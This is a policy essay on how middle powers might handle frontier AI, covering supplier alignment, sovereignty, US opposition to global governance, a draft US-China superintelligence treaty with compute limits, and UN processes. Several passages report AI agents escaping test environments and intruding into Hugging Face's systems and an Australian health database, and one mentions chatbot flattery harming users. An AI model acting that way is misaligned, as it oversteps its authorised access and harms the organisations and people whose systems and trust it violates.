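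A second approach is to align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. Abu Dhabi is the site of a large data centre under the Stargate initiative. Chatham House considers alignment the most rational choice for some countries, particularly those with acute security threats or little technical capacity. They get advanced technology quickly and avoid much of the cost of innovation. In exchange, they may have to accept the superpower's standards and values, and they have few options if its priorities change.

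Aligning with one superpower also spares a government from developing capabilities at home or managing systems from several suppliers. Other countries have taken on those tasks. South Korea is developing its own models through a publicly supported competition among domestic consortia. The research group Epoch AI has added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. Kazakhstan has kept ties with both superpowers. It signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

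A government can also pay for sovereignty and get less than it expected. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the pursuit of sovereign AI with earlier struggles over oil and describes how technology companies have learned to sell "sovereign" clouds and language models as services. A local data centre may satisfy a rule that data must stay in the country even though its chips, software and updates come from abroad. Buyers would need to know which of these supplies a foreign government could cut off and how soon the service would fail without them.

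### Keeping a choice between the superpowers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) distinguishes dependence, which no middle power can avoid, from subordination. A dependent country buys American models or Chinese robots. It becomes subordinate when it can no longer refuse a supplier's political demands because it has no other way to run essential systems. The goal is therefore to keep enough capacity and alternatives to refuse such demands.

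Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries would share the parts of AI development that need scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on industrial AI for hospitals, electricity grids, railways and similar systems, where American companies are less dominant than in general-purpose models. China is very strong in robotics, but regulators may reject a Chinese controller in a critical system, however low its price. Governments would also make binding commitments to buy from one another's companies, giving those companies revenue to borrow against and data from real operations.

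Japan's Noetra project shows the promise and limits of this approach. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robotics and industry. But its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the project will remain exposed to American export controls.

Money is a larger obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding sources can supply tens of billions. The European Commission's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI computing centres offered up to €10 billion of public funding, whereas five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is pessimistic about the whole aim and warns that AI may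 widen the gap between middle powers and great powers.

Washington might also object to a second group of suppliers. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter that became public in August. Under the draft, recipients could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with its own. China's new organisation was the immediate target, but the draft did not name China, and its wording could cover a joint project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

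### Four futures and the decisions they call for

How much a country should spend on securing access and capability depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil's Carnegie paper, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), builds four scenarios from two uncertainties: the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the size of the gap between the leading models and low-cost substitutes, such as open-source ones.

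In *Chokepoint World*, AI progress is fast and the gap between leading developers and their rivals is large. Huge amounts of computing power produce dramatic gains, and developers learn to stop rivals from copying their models, including by distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs). The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access. Middle powers do best if they already hold a position in the supply chain, or some other source of mutual dependence, that makes Washington reluctant to exclude them. Such positions take years to build, so a government that fears this scenario has to start building one before the scenario arrives.

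The name *Tiered Access* fits a world where the gap is large but progress is slower. A government would have more time to negotiate a place among the trusted countries and meet any security conditions. *Transform or Die* suggests fast progress with a small gap. Withholding a model would achieve little because good substitutes would be cheap. The countries in most trouble would be those whose companies, schools and ministries changed too slowly, while their criminals had the same cheap models. *Adopt for Advantage* is presumably the world of slow progress and a small gap. AI would be more like an ordinary technology there, and a country would gain more from skills and steady investment in using it than from an expensive national model.

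Building a frontier model of their own is therefore a risky investment for middle powers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht put the cost of a joint project by allied democracies at roughly $500 billion over four years, and doubted that any treasury would agree to pay its share. The project would be most valuable if the gap were large and no substitute existed. If the gap were small, the members would have spent the money on something only slightly better than what they could get for free. Aligning exclusively with one superpower has a similar weakness, because it gives up alternatives that might turn out to be good enough.

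Winter-Levy and colleagues find that supply-chain chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that most threaten middle powers. They also advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes without waiting for certainty. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large early bet that succeeded, but the example is selective, since many such industrial bets fail.

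Two further measures seem sensible in all four worlds, though for different reasons. A country needs defences against cyberattacks if dangerous models are cheap and widespread, and also if they are scarce and it cannot get one to find weaknesses in its own systems. Officials who can test and buy AI competently are useful whether they are choosing among many models or negotiating for one.

Advocates of securing access first disagree about how to use a chokepoint. Winter-Levy and colleagues treat it as leverage. Brookings says Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supply of chipmaking equipment and memory to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes instead that the superpower will notice the mutual dependence and restrain itself.

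### The reply from those who want rules first

Supporters of early rules answer that better hospitals and stronger networks will help a country against ordinary misuse, but that no national strategy can protect it if a developer abroad loses control of a very powerful system. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the companion study to ControlAI's plan, uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for when a middle power allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning the race. The middle power also has to hope that the winner avoids a catastrophe, and has little control over whether it does.

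Leicht could accept all of this and still say that middle powers cannot prevent the catastrophe, so they should work on what they can change. The two sides therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether outsiders can affect frontier development. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, gives a reason for middle powers to negotiate even if they cannot affect it today. Governments that prepare together now will have procedures and some shared trust when a crisis makes the superpowers more willing to act, while those that don't may have to improvise under severe time pressure.

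The other reply is that if each government negotiates its own access, a supplier can offer the first one favourable terms and use that deal to put pressure on the next. Countries may compete to provide cheaper energy, looser rules or a more accommodating foreign policy. In *The Future's Not Set*, a response to Leicht's costed plan for a joint frontier model, guywj argues that Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy and other assets are each fragile alone but could win access for a coalition that pooled them. Brookings also wants collective action, so this objection applies mainly to separate national deals.

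Leicht thinks a middle power that has secured access and is in a position of strength might once again affect AI development and become part of a third centre of gravity. But a country whose economy relies on a favourable arrangement with American developers has more to lose by annoying them, and may never find the right moment to ask for binding tests. A written promise of access that did not depend on the country's position on safety rules would reduce this problem, though suppliers have little reason to offer one.

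### Common ground and competition for resources

Many people want both national capability and shared rules. William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, recommends that middle powers agree shared norms on new threats, cultivate sovereign power, reform existing institutions and build smaller networks of cooperation (Hague, 2026). Evaluation institutes serve both purposes, because their staff can tell a government which imported model is safe to use in a hospital and can also work on a common international test. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and that this should not be seen as weakening its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

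The overlap extends to funding. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on middle powers, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. It invited projects that build leverage, use leverage to make AI safer, or help the great powers coordinate. Its advisers include both Leicht and Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation signed the Paris declaration.

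But a fund of that size can support only so many projects, and Leicht explicitly wants major funders to move money and talented people away from attempts to influence frontier development. Governments face the same choice about how to use their diplomats. In August 2026 *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, from the think tank British Progress, argued that this mission should be to build leverage by making Britain's continued access to AI useful to both Washington and the developers, and by preparing to cope without it. A month later the prime minister said that Britain wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20. British officials may have to ask Washington for access and for its consent to rules in the same year, and could be pressed to give up one to get the other.

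## The case against global AI governance, and why governments make it

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump denounced any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, a day after Norway and Finland launched their call for control of frontier models. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that he promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", while watching the technology closely and keeping the American lead safely and responsibly.

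The Security Council took up the subject the next day. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

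Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, briefed the members, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify them.

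Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that Washington wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. In another passage, quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), he said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios therefore accepted talks about AI only if they would not lead to an institution with authority over it.

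The American position hardened after the Paris summit of February 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, but he also called for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it, which left room for some shared rules. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary from an American think tank, took the speech to mean that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

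### Slow institutions and captured ones

Trump complained in his speech of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected", according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026). People who favour international cooperation share part of this complaint. The Stimson Center's *ai on the agenda* observes that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams, while AI changes faster than diplomats can agree. A treaty can take years to negotiate and more years to enter into force. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, for example, had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. By the time a treaty takes effect, its definitions may describe obsolete systems, and changing them requires another negotiation.

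Slowness is an argument against a global body only if someone else would do the same work faster, and a global body can do some of its work quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the UN's Scientific Panel had published a brief on the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September. Writing a report is much easier than agreeing a rule, but governments could speed up rule-making by putting a general duty to test models in a treaty and leaving the details to a technical committee that can revise them every few months. This would give unelected officials more power, so a government that objects to both slowness and bureaucrats would have less reason for the first objection and more for the second.

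Capture means that an institution comes to serve a particular interest instead of the public. In Paris, Vance suggested that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A testing regime that OpenAI can easily afford might ruin a small competitor. Three of the Council's four briefers ran AI companies, but they didn't all want the same thing. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for more open-source AI and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, which would be awkward for developers that keep their systems closed.

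President Lula of Brazil sees the danger of capture coming from companies instead. In the General Assembly, he accused a handful of them of promoting a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN. Companies lobby national regulators too, so the possibility of capture does not by itself favour national rules over international ones. The sceptics' better argument is that voters can remove a government that has given in to lobbyists, but no electorate can remove the leadership of a UN agency. Anyone proposing a new institution would need some substitute for elections, such as published decisions, a right to withdraw or a fixed date on which its powers expire.

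### Liberty and sovereignty

Kratsios also made the political argument in September 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger that AI will be used "for tyranny and conquest". The reasoning is presumably that expensive rules leave the technology to a few companies and governments, and that a body able to decide who may build advanced AI would be dangerous whoever controlled it. Five months later the American representative cited sovereignty when voting against the UN's Scientific Panel.

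These fears would be justified if an international body could license or forbid the training of models, or inspect data centres without the host country's consent. None of the proposals that Xinhua reported from the Council meeting went that far. Amodei's proposal would leave each government to pass its own laws, although verification would have to intrude somewhat on companies, and possibly government facilities, to satisfy a rival. The argument is much stronger against a powerful global regulator than against a common form for reporting incidents.

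Amodei and Altman also told the Council that the power of AI should not be concentrated in one company or country. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Both men share the American government's fear of concentrated power, but they think that leaving AI to its present owners would also concentrate power.

The sovereignty argument against shared rules may be weaker for a country that does not host the developers. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an agent developed by OpenAI had infiltrated an Australian government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes the target as a database of health statistics. Australia's legal independence did not keep a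 foreign company's system out of its computers. A shared rule requiring developers to report such incidents promptly would slightly limit Australia's freedom to set its own policy, but might give it more control over its own networks.

President Macron of France similarly treated sovereignty as a reason for oversight. He told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the systems it uses, rather than depend on a few private companies.

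### The cost of rules in a race

Trump told the General Assembly that whoever masters AI first wins, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). On this view, a country that follows shared rules gives an advantage to a rival that signs them and cheats, or never signs.

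Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face, while defending itself against OpenAI's agents, relied on a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. His example supports this argument, since restrictions on misuse can evidently hinder a defender and send a customer to a foreign competitor. However, he was not describing an international rule, and a regulator could require exceptions for defenders.

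A race justifies rejecting shared rules only under three fairly demanding conditions: the rules must slow development noticeably, the rival must be able to break them without being caught, and the winner must be able to control what it has built. The third condition matters because a country does not win by being first to build a system it cannot control. Trump's argument works best against a country restraining itself alone. A rule that binds both rivals slows both, so a government worried about falling behind has a reason to want verification to succeed.

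Bengio told the Council that the race was "not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it. He said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." On 12 September Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported it, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown.

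Bengio's reply does not answer the government's concern, though it correctly describes the companies, which can decide to train less. If several American developers agreed to slow down, a Chinese developer could carry on. To work, the agreement would need either China's participation or a lead long enough for the American developers to use some of it on safety.

The argument also applies poorly to most middle powers, because they have no frontier developer and so cannot lose first place by regulating. They could still lose investment and access to new products, but these losses are more ordinary and easier to estimate.

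### Whether national law is enough

According to Reuters, Trump has argued that the United States does not need new AI-specific regulations. In a post responding to Amodei's essay, he said the administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

Governments that oppose global AI governance have a serious case. Fraud, hacking and negligence are unlawful whatever tools people use, and regulators of medicines, banks and aircraft know more about those fields than a general AI authority would. National officials can also compel a company to hand over documents and punish it if it refuses, whereas an international body usually has to ask a government to do this.

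But national law is enough only if it covers the conduct, the authorities enforce it, and people harmed abroad can use it. The summer's incidents raise doubts about all three. Bengio said that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", but criminal law commonly requires a guilty state of mind. That is hard to attribute to software, and the developer may not have intended or foreseen the intrusion. In the Australian case, the company was subject mainly to American authorities, who may well act for a foreign victim but do not have to.

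Amodei answered the claim by telling the Council that "no nation can manage this alone". A sceptic could agree and still prefer contacts between national authorities to a global institution. Police forces share evidence across borders without a world police force, and national authorities could share mandatory incident reports in the same way. This more moderate position is close to what some of the briefers requested. The remaining disagreement is over who decides what counts as an incident and whether a government may keep one secret.

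### Whether the risks are overstated

In 2025 Kratsios described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangers progress. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". In the General Assembly, he compared people who warn about AI to people who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years.

The comparison rests on factual errors. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press report (Borenstein, 2026), traces it to a 2018 UN report, which estimated that the world would pass 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming in about 12 years. The UN report did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also said that the planet had been cooling, but US government data show that it warmed by about 0.45 degrees over the past 12 years. These errors remove one reason for dismissing warnings about AI, but they do not show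 that the warnings are right.

The evidence on AI supports some parts of the warnings better than others. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days in its timeline of the July attack, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during similar tests. Bengio told ambassadors that independent experts had validated the dangerous behaviour. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but it is hard to explain documented intrusions that way.

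These intrusions show that AI agents can leave a test environment and attack a real target. How likely such agents are to cause irreversible harm is much less certain, and Borenstein describes the Scientific Panel as warning of a slight but real potential for it. Whether a slight chance justifies an international institution depends on how bad the outcome would be, what the institution would cost and how much it would reduce the chance. A government could accept all the facts about the July attack and still think the institution is not worth the cost.

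Delangue, whose company was the victim, took a position between the two camps. He warned the Council against fear-based stories and science-fiction imagery, but also wanted stronger global standards for disclosing incidents. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had treated the issue like a film and Trump had treated it as nothing, and that neither approach was helpful. Trump also said in the same speech that "we have to be careful", which is inconsistent with dismissing the issue as a hoax.

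### Interests behind the American position

Washington's interests help explain why it finds these arguments persuasive, but they don't show whether the arguments are right.

Rivalry with China is the most obvious interest. Trump said that America was winning the AI race, and a country in the lead has little reason to let others write rules that might slow it down. The location of the industry also matters, because rules for frontier developers would apply mostly to American companies. The United States would bear much of the burden, while countries that host none of these companies would share in the decisions. When Kratsios offered allies a share in the benefits, he was offering them American products, which would earn the United States money and influence.

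Distrust of the UN goes well beyond AI. In the same speech, Trump attacked the International Criminal Court, criticised UNESCO, from which he had withdrawn the United States, and accused the International Maritime Organization of trying to impose a global carbon tax on shipping, which Washington had stopped. He also claimed credit for a 15 percent cut in the UN's budget. A government with this view of international bodies would probably have opposed an AI agency even if its AI industry were small. But Washington applies its distrust selectively. *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) describes it as supporting some UN functions while letting others wither, and Trump conceded that the organisation had "great potential". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), former American official Esther Brimmer did not think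 the United States was ready to leave the UN altogether.

Domestic politics reinforces the position. Roytburg reports that Trump's supporters and venture capitalists have attacked AI safety advocates. The investors distrust effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good for a given effort and has funded much work on AI risk. Trump has also compared AI safety advocates to climate campaigners, whom much of his coalition already dislikes.

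The American government was not simply speaking for the industry. The heads of two leading American developers went to the UN to ask for common standards, while their government opposed new global structures at the same meeting. The public views of Nvidia's chief executive were closer to the president's. Nvidia sells chips to developers everywhere, so it has a more direct interest in fast growth.

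### Sceptics among other governments

Russia made a similar argument about sovereignty at the Council meeting. Its deputy representative said that states should decide on AI controls at the national level, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua). Each condition would protect a country that is behind in AI. Consensus would let Russia block a text, and an intergovernmental format would reduce the role of the mostly American companies that had just addressed the Council.

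The Indian government concluded in its AI guidelines of November 2025 that the country did not need a separate AI law for the time being, because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. It has resisted international rules more openly on military AI. In December 2023 India was one of a handful of states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. It argued that a binding treaty was premature and that the subject belonged in existing talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which work by consensus. India has long objected to agreements that preserve the advantages of countries that developed a technology first. It refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for that reason, and limits on advanced AI could look similar to a country that hopes to build more of it. Yet India hosted the 2026 summit, which produced a voluntary declaration,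 so its doubts are much more about binding rules than about cooperation.

Argentina's objection is ideological and closer to Trump's. In September 2024 President Javier Milei told the General Assembly that the UN had become a many-tentacled Leviathan that wanted to decide how every country and its citizens should live. He withdrew Argentina's support from the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement. One of the pact's annexes, the Global Digital Compact, called for the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI that the UN later created.

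Milei also has economic reasons. His government has presented Argentina to American technology companies as a lightly regulated place to invest, and in October 2025 OpenAI and the company Sur Energy announced plans for a large data centre there. In the same month the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion currency swap line, which made Washington's goodwill unusually valuable. Even so, Argentina did not join the United States in voting against the UN's Scientific Panel.

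Japan prefers voluntary rules but is not a sceptic in the same sense as Argentina. Its AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use and sets no penalties for companies, partly because the government worried that the country was falling behind in both. In 2023 Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. It has also signed the Council of Europe's treaty and the Paris declaration, and is likely to support common testing.

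The United States wants to keep its lead in AI and its authority over the companies that provide it. Sceptical mid-sized governments generally have less to protect and more to gain from another country's favour. They may want investment, good relations with a supplier or protector, or time to develop an industry before others set the limits. They can also benefit from restraint elsewhere, because if larger markets make models safer, a country with few rules gets the safer models and may still attract companies that dislike regulation. A small market can do this because its absence from shared rules changes little, but the country where the models are made cannot.

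### Control at home, rejection abroad

The American government intervenes in the business of AI companies. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. The government also used export controls to cut off foreign access briefly in June.

These actions help show which sceptical argument matters most in practice. A government that believed the risks were a hoax would have little reason to delay a powerful model, and one that put speed above everything would not cut its own companies off from foreign customers. Both actions fit the sovereignty argument, which holds that the United States may restrict American AI as much as it likes and no one else may. They also serve ordinary political ends, since a president with wide discretion can reward some companies and punish others. In the post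 about criminal and regulatory power, Trump singled out Amodei.

Washington does not refuse every international commitment. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents as one of three tracks on which governance was moving that autumn, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and UN processes. An agreement between two governments leaves each with a veto and creates no institution above them.

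Middle powers still face rules for frontier AI even when the United States is sceptical of global governance. Decisions in Washington already determine which models a hospital in Canada or a bank in Kenya can use, and neither country has a vote on them.

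## The case that rules must include the superpowers or the whole UN

Many people who want international rules for frontier AI do not think a coalition of like-minded middle powers should write them. Some want the United States and China to agree on limits first, because the limits would apply mostly to companies and computers in those two countries. Others think rules for a technology used everywhere lack authority unless every country can help write them.

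The simplest argument for starting with the superpowers is that they have most of the computing power. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to figures from the UN's Scientific Panel that Brookings cites. Even if all other countries agreed on rules, those rules would cover only about a tenth of this computing power.

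Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China have to lead an agreement and then extend it to the rest of the world. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control. They estimate that if the United States paused development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

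### A draft agreement with two governments in charge

The draft would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, which might take decades. An Executive Council would set policy, appoint a Director-General and adopt the budget. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and new decisions would need the consent of both. A technical body under the Director-General would track chips, monitor their use and oversee research controls, but either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change a limit immediately, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

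The draft's main limits are on the number of computing operations used to train a model and the number of chips in one place. It measures chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
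| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

The prohibition starts at a hundredth of the computing power that California's Senate Bill 53 uses to define a frontier model, so it would stop many projects that nobody now calls frontier AI, including some that middle powers might want for sovereign AI. Two models released in 2025 exceeded the limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used roughly four times the permitted amount, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B used roughly five times.

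The chip limit is better at preventing prohibited training runs than at preventing runs that evade the monitoring rule. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around four years at half capacity to perform 10^24 operations, but only about two weeks to perform 10^22. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a training run that should have had approval.

Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today. They therefore propose restricting research as well, although they accept that doing so is normally a bad idea.

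To check compliance, governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to large clusters until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring that could do part of the inspectors' work. Checking research is harder, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them and protect those who reported violations.

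The voting rules may weaken these checks. The Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so either superpower could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly compensates by protecting each side's right to gather its own intelligence, for example by satellite. A middle power that could not do this would have to trust what the superpowers told it.

Other states could join, and the aim is for nearly all to do so. Members would keep access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and might face sanctions or, if they pursued superintelligence, action to disrupt their work. Members outside the Council could take part in its debates by invitation. Scher and colleagues expect the Council might later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, which could help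 a country such as the Netherlands more than Kenya. They defend the small Council by arguing that an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve each change.

Scher and colleagues model parts of their proposed agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. They want stronger enforcement than that treaty has because they think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A government that doubts this has much less reason to accept the research ban, the inspections and the loss of future AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues say neither superpower was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building.

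### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have since taken a few steps of that kind. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. Before the first round, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the talks to solve no major problems but thought they might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Economic officials then met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

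The leaders announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which both commit the countries to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the US president's preferred name for it, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Neither statement limits what a company may train or release.

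Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the new working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating. The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Bessent wanted each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. In mid-November, however, public documents still did not specify who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is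 a real danger with AI agents, because an intrusion by an agent that has escaped a test can look much like one that a foreign government ordered. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that revealed nothing sensitive.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This commitment goes beyond the September text, but its scope is uncertain. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent refers both to "any military decisions"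 and, more narrowly, to major military actions. If a human approved a large operation but software chose the individual targets, that would satisfy the narrower version but perhaps not the broader one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding appears to extend that principle to conventional operations, but it falls far short of the draft agreement. In the same interview, Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The draft would require them to give up that lead.

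### The UN's claim to speak for everyone

Supporters of universal rules think an agreement between the superpowers has the same main fault as a middle-power club, since it would include even fewer governments and leave most without a say. They also argue that a government is more likely to enforce a rule it helped write, and that experts from a few rich countries may design tests that miss problems in other languages or in places with weak public services.

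The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue are attempts to include everyone. The Panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for the Dialogue to discuss. Its experts come from all five UN regions, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

All 193 member states had a seat at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, which the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired. Delegates discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between countries with and without the technology, safety, human rights and oversight. Secretary-General Guterres asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and for all AI data centres to use renewable energy by 2030. The United States had voted against the Panel but still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

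Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. This should worry middle powers that hope others will join a coalition on testing and incident reports, since many governments evidently care more about capacity-building. The two aims can overlap, because a country without trained staff or computing power cannot evaluate a model. A coalition that offered to pay for evaluators in poorer countries would probably attract more members than one that only asked them to sign a declaration.

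The Panel's preliminary report contained evidence that each side could use. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling these agents lagged behind. It documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. It argued that the divide between countries depends on their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as on their access to it. The Panel also noted that governments need scientific evidence to make rules, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

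The co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Brookings also points to an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues arguing that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. Participants in a Brookings forum in July were moderately positive about the Geneva meeting. Some considered it the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South, broadly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate beyond that session. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can follow up the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, because their mandates are non-military.

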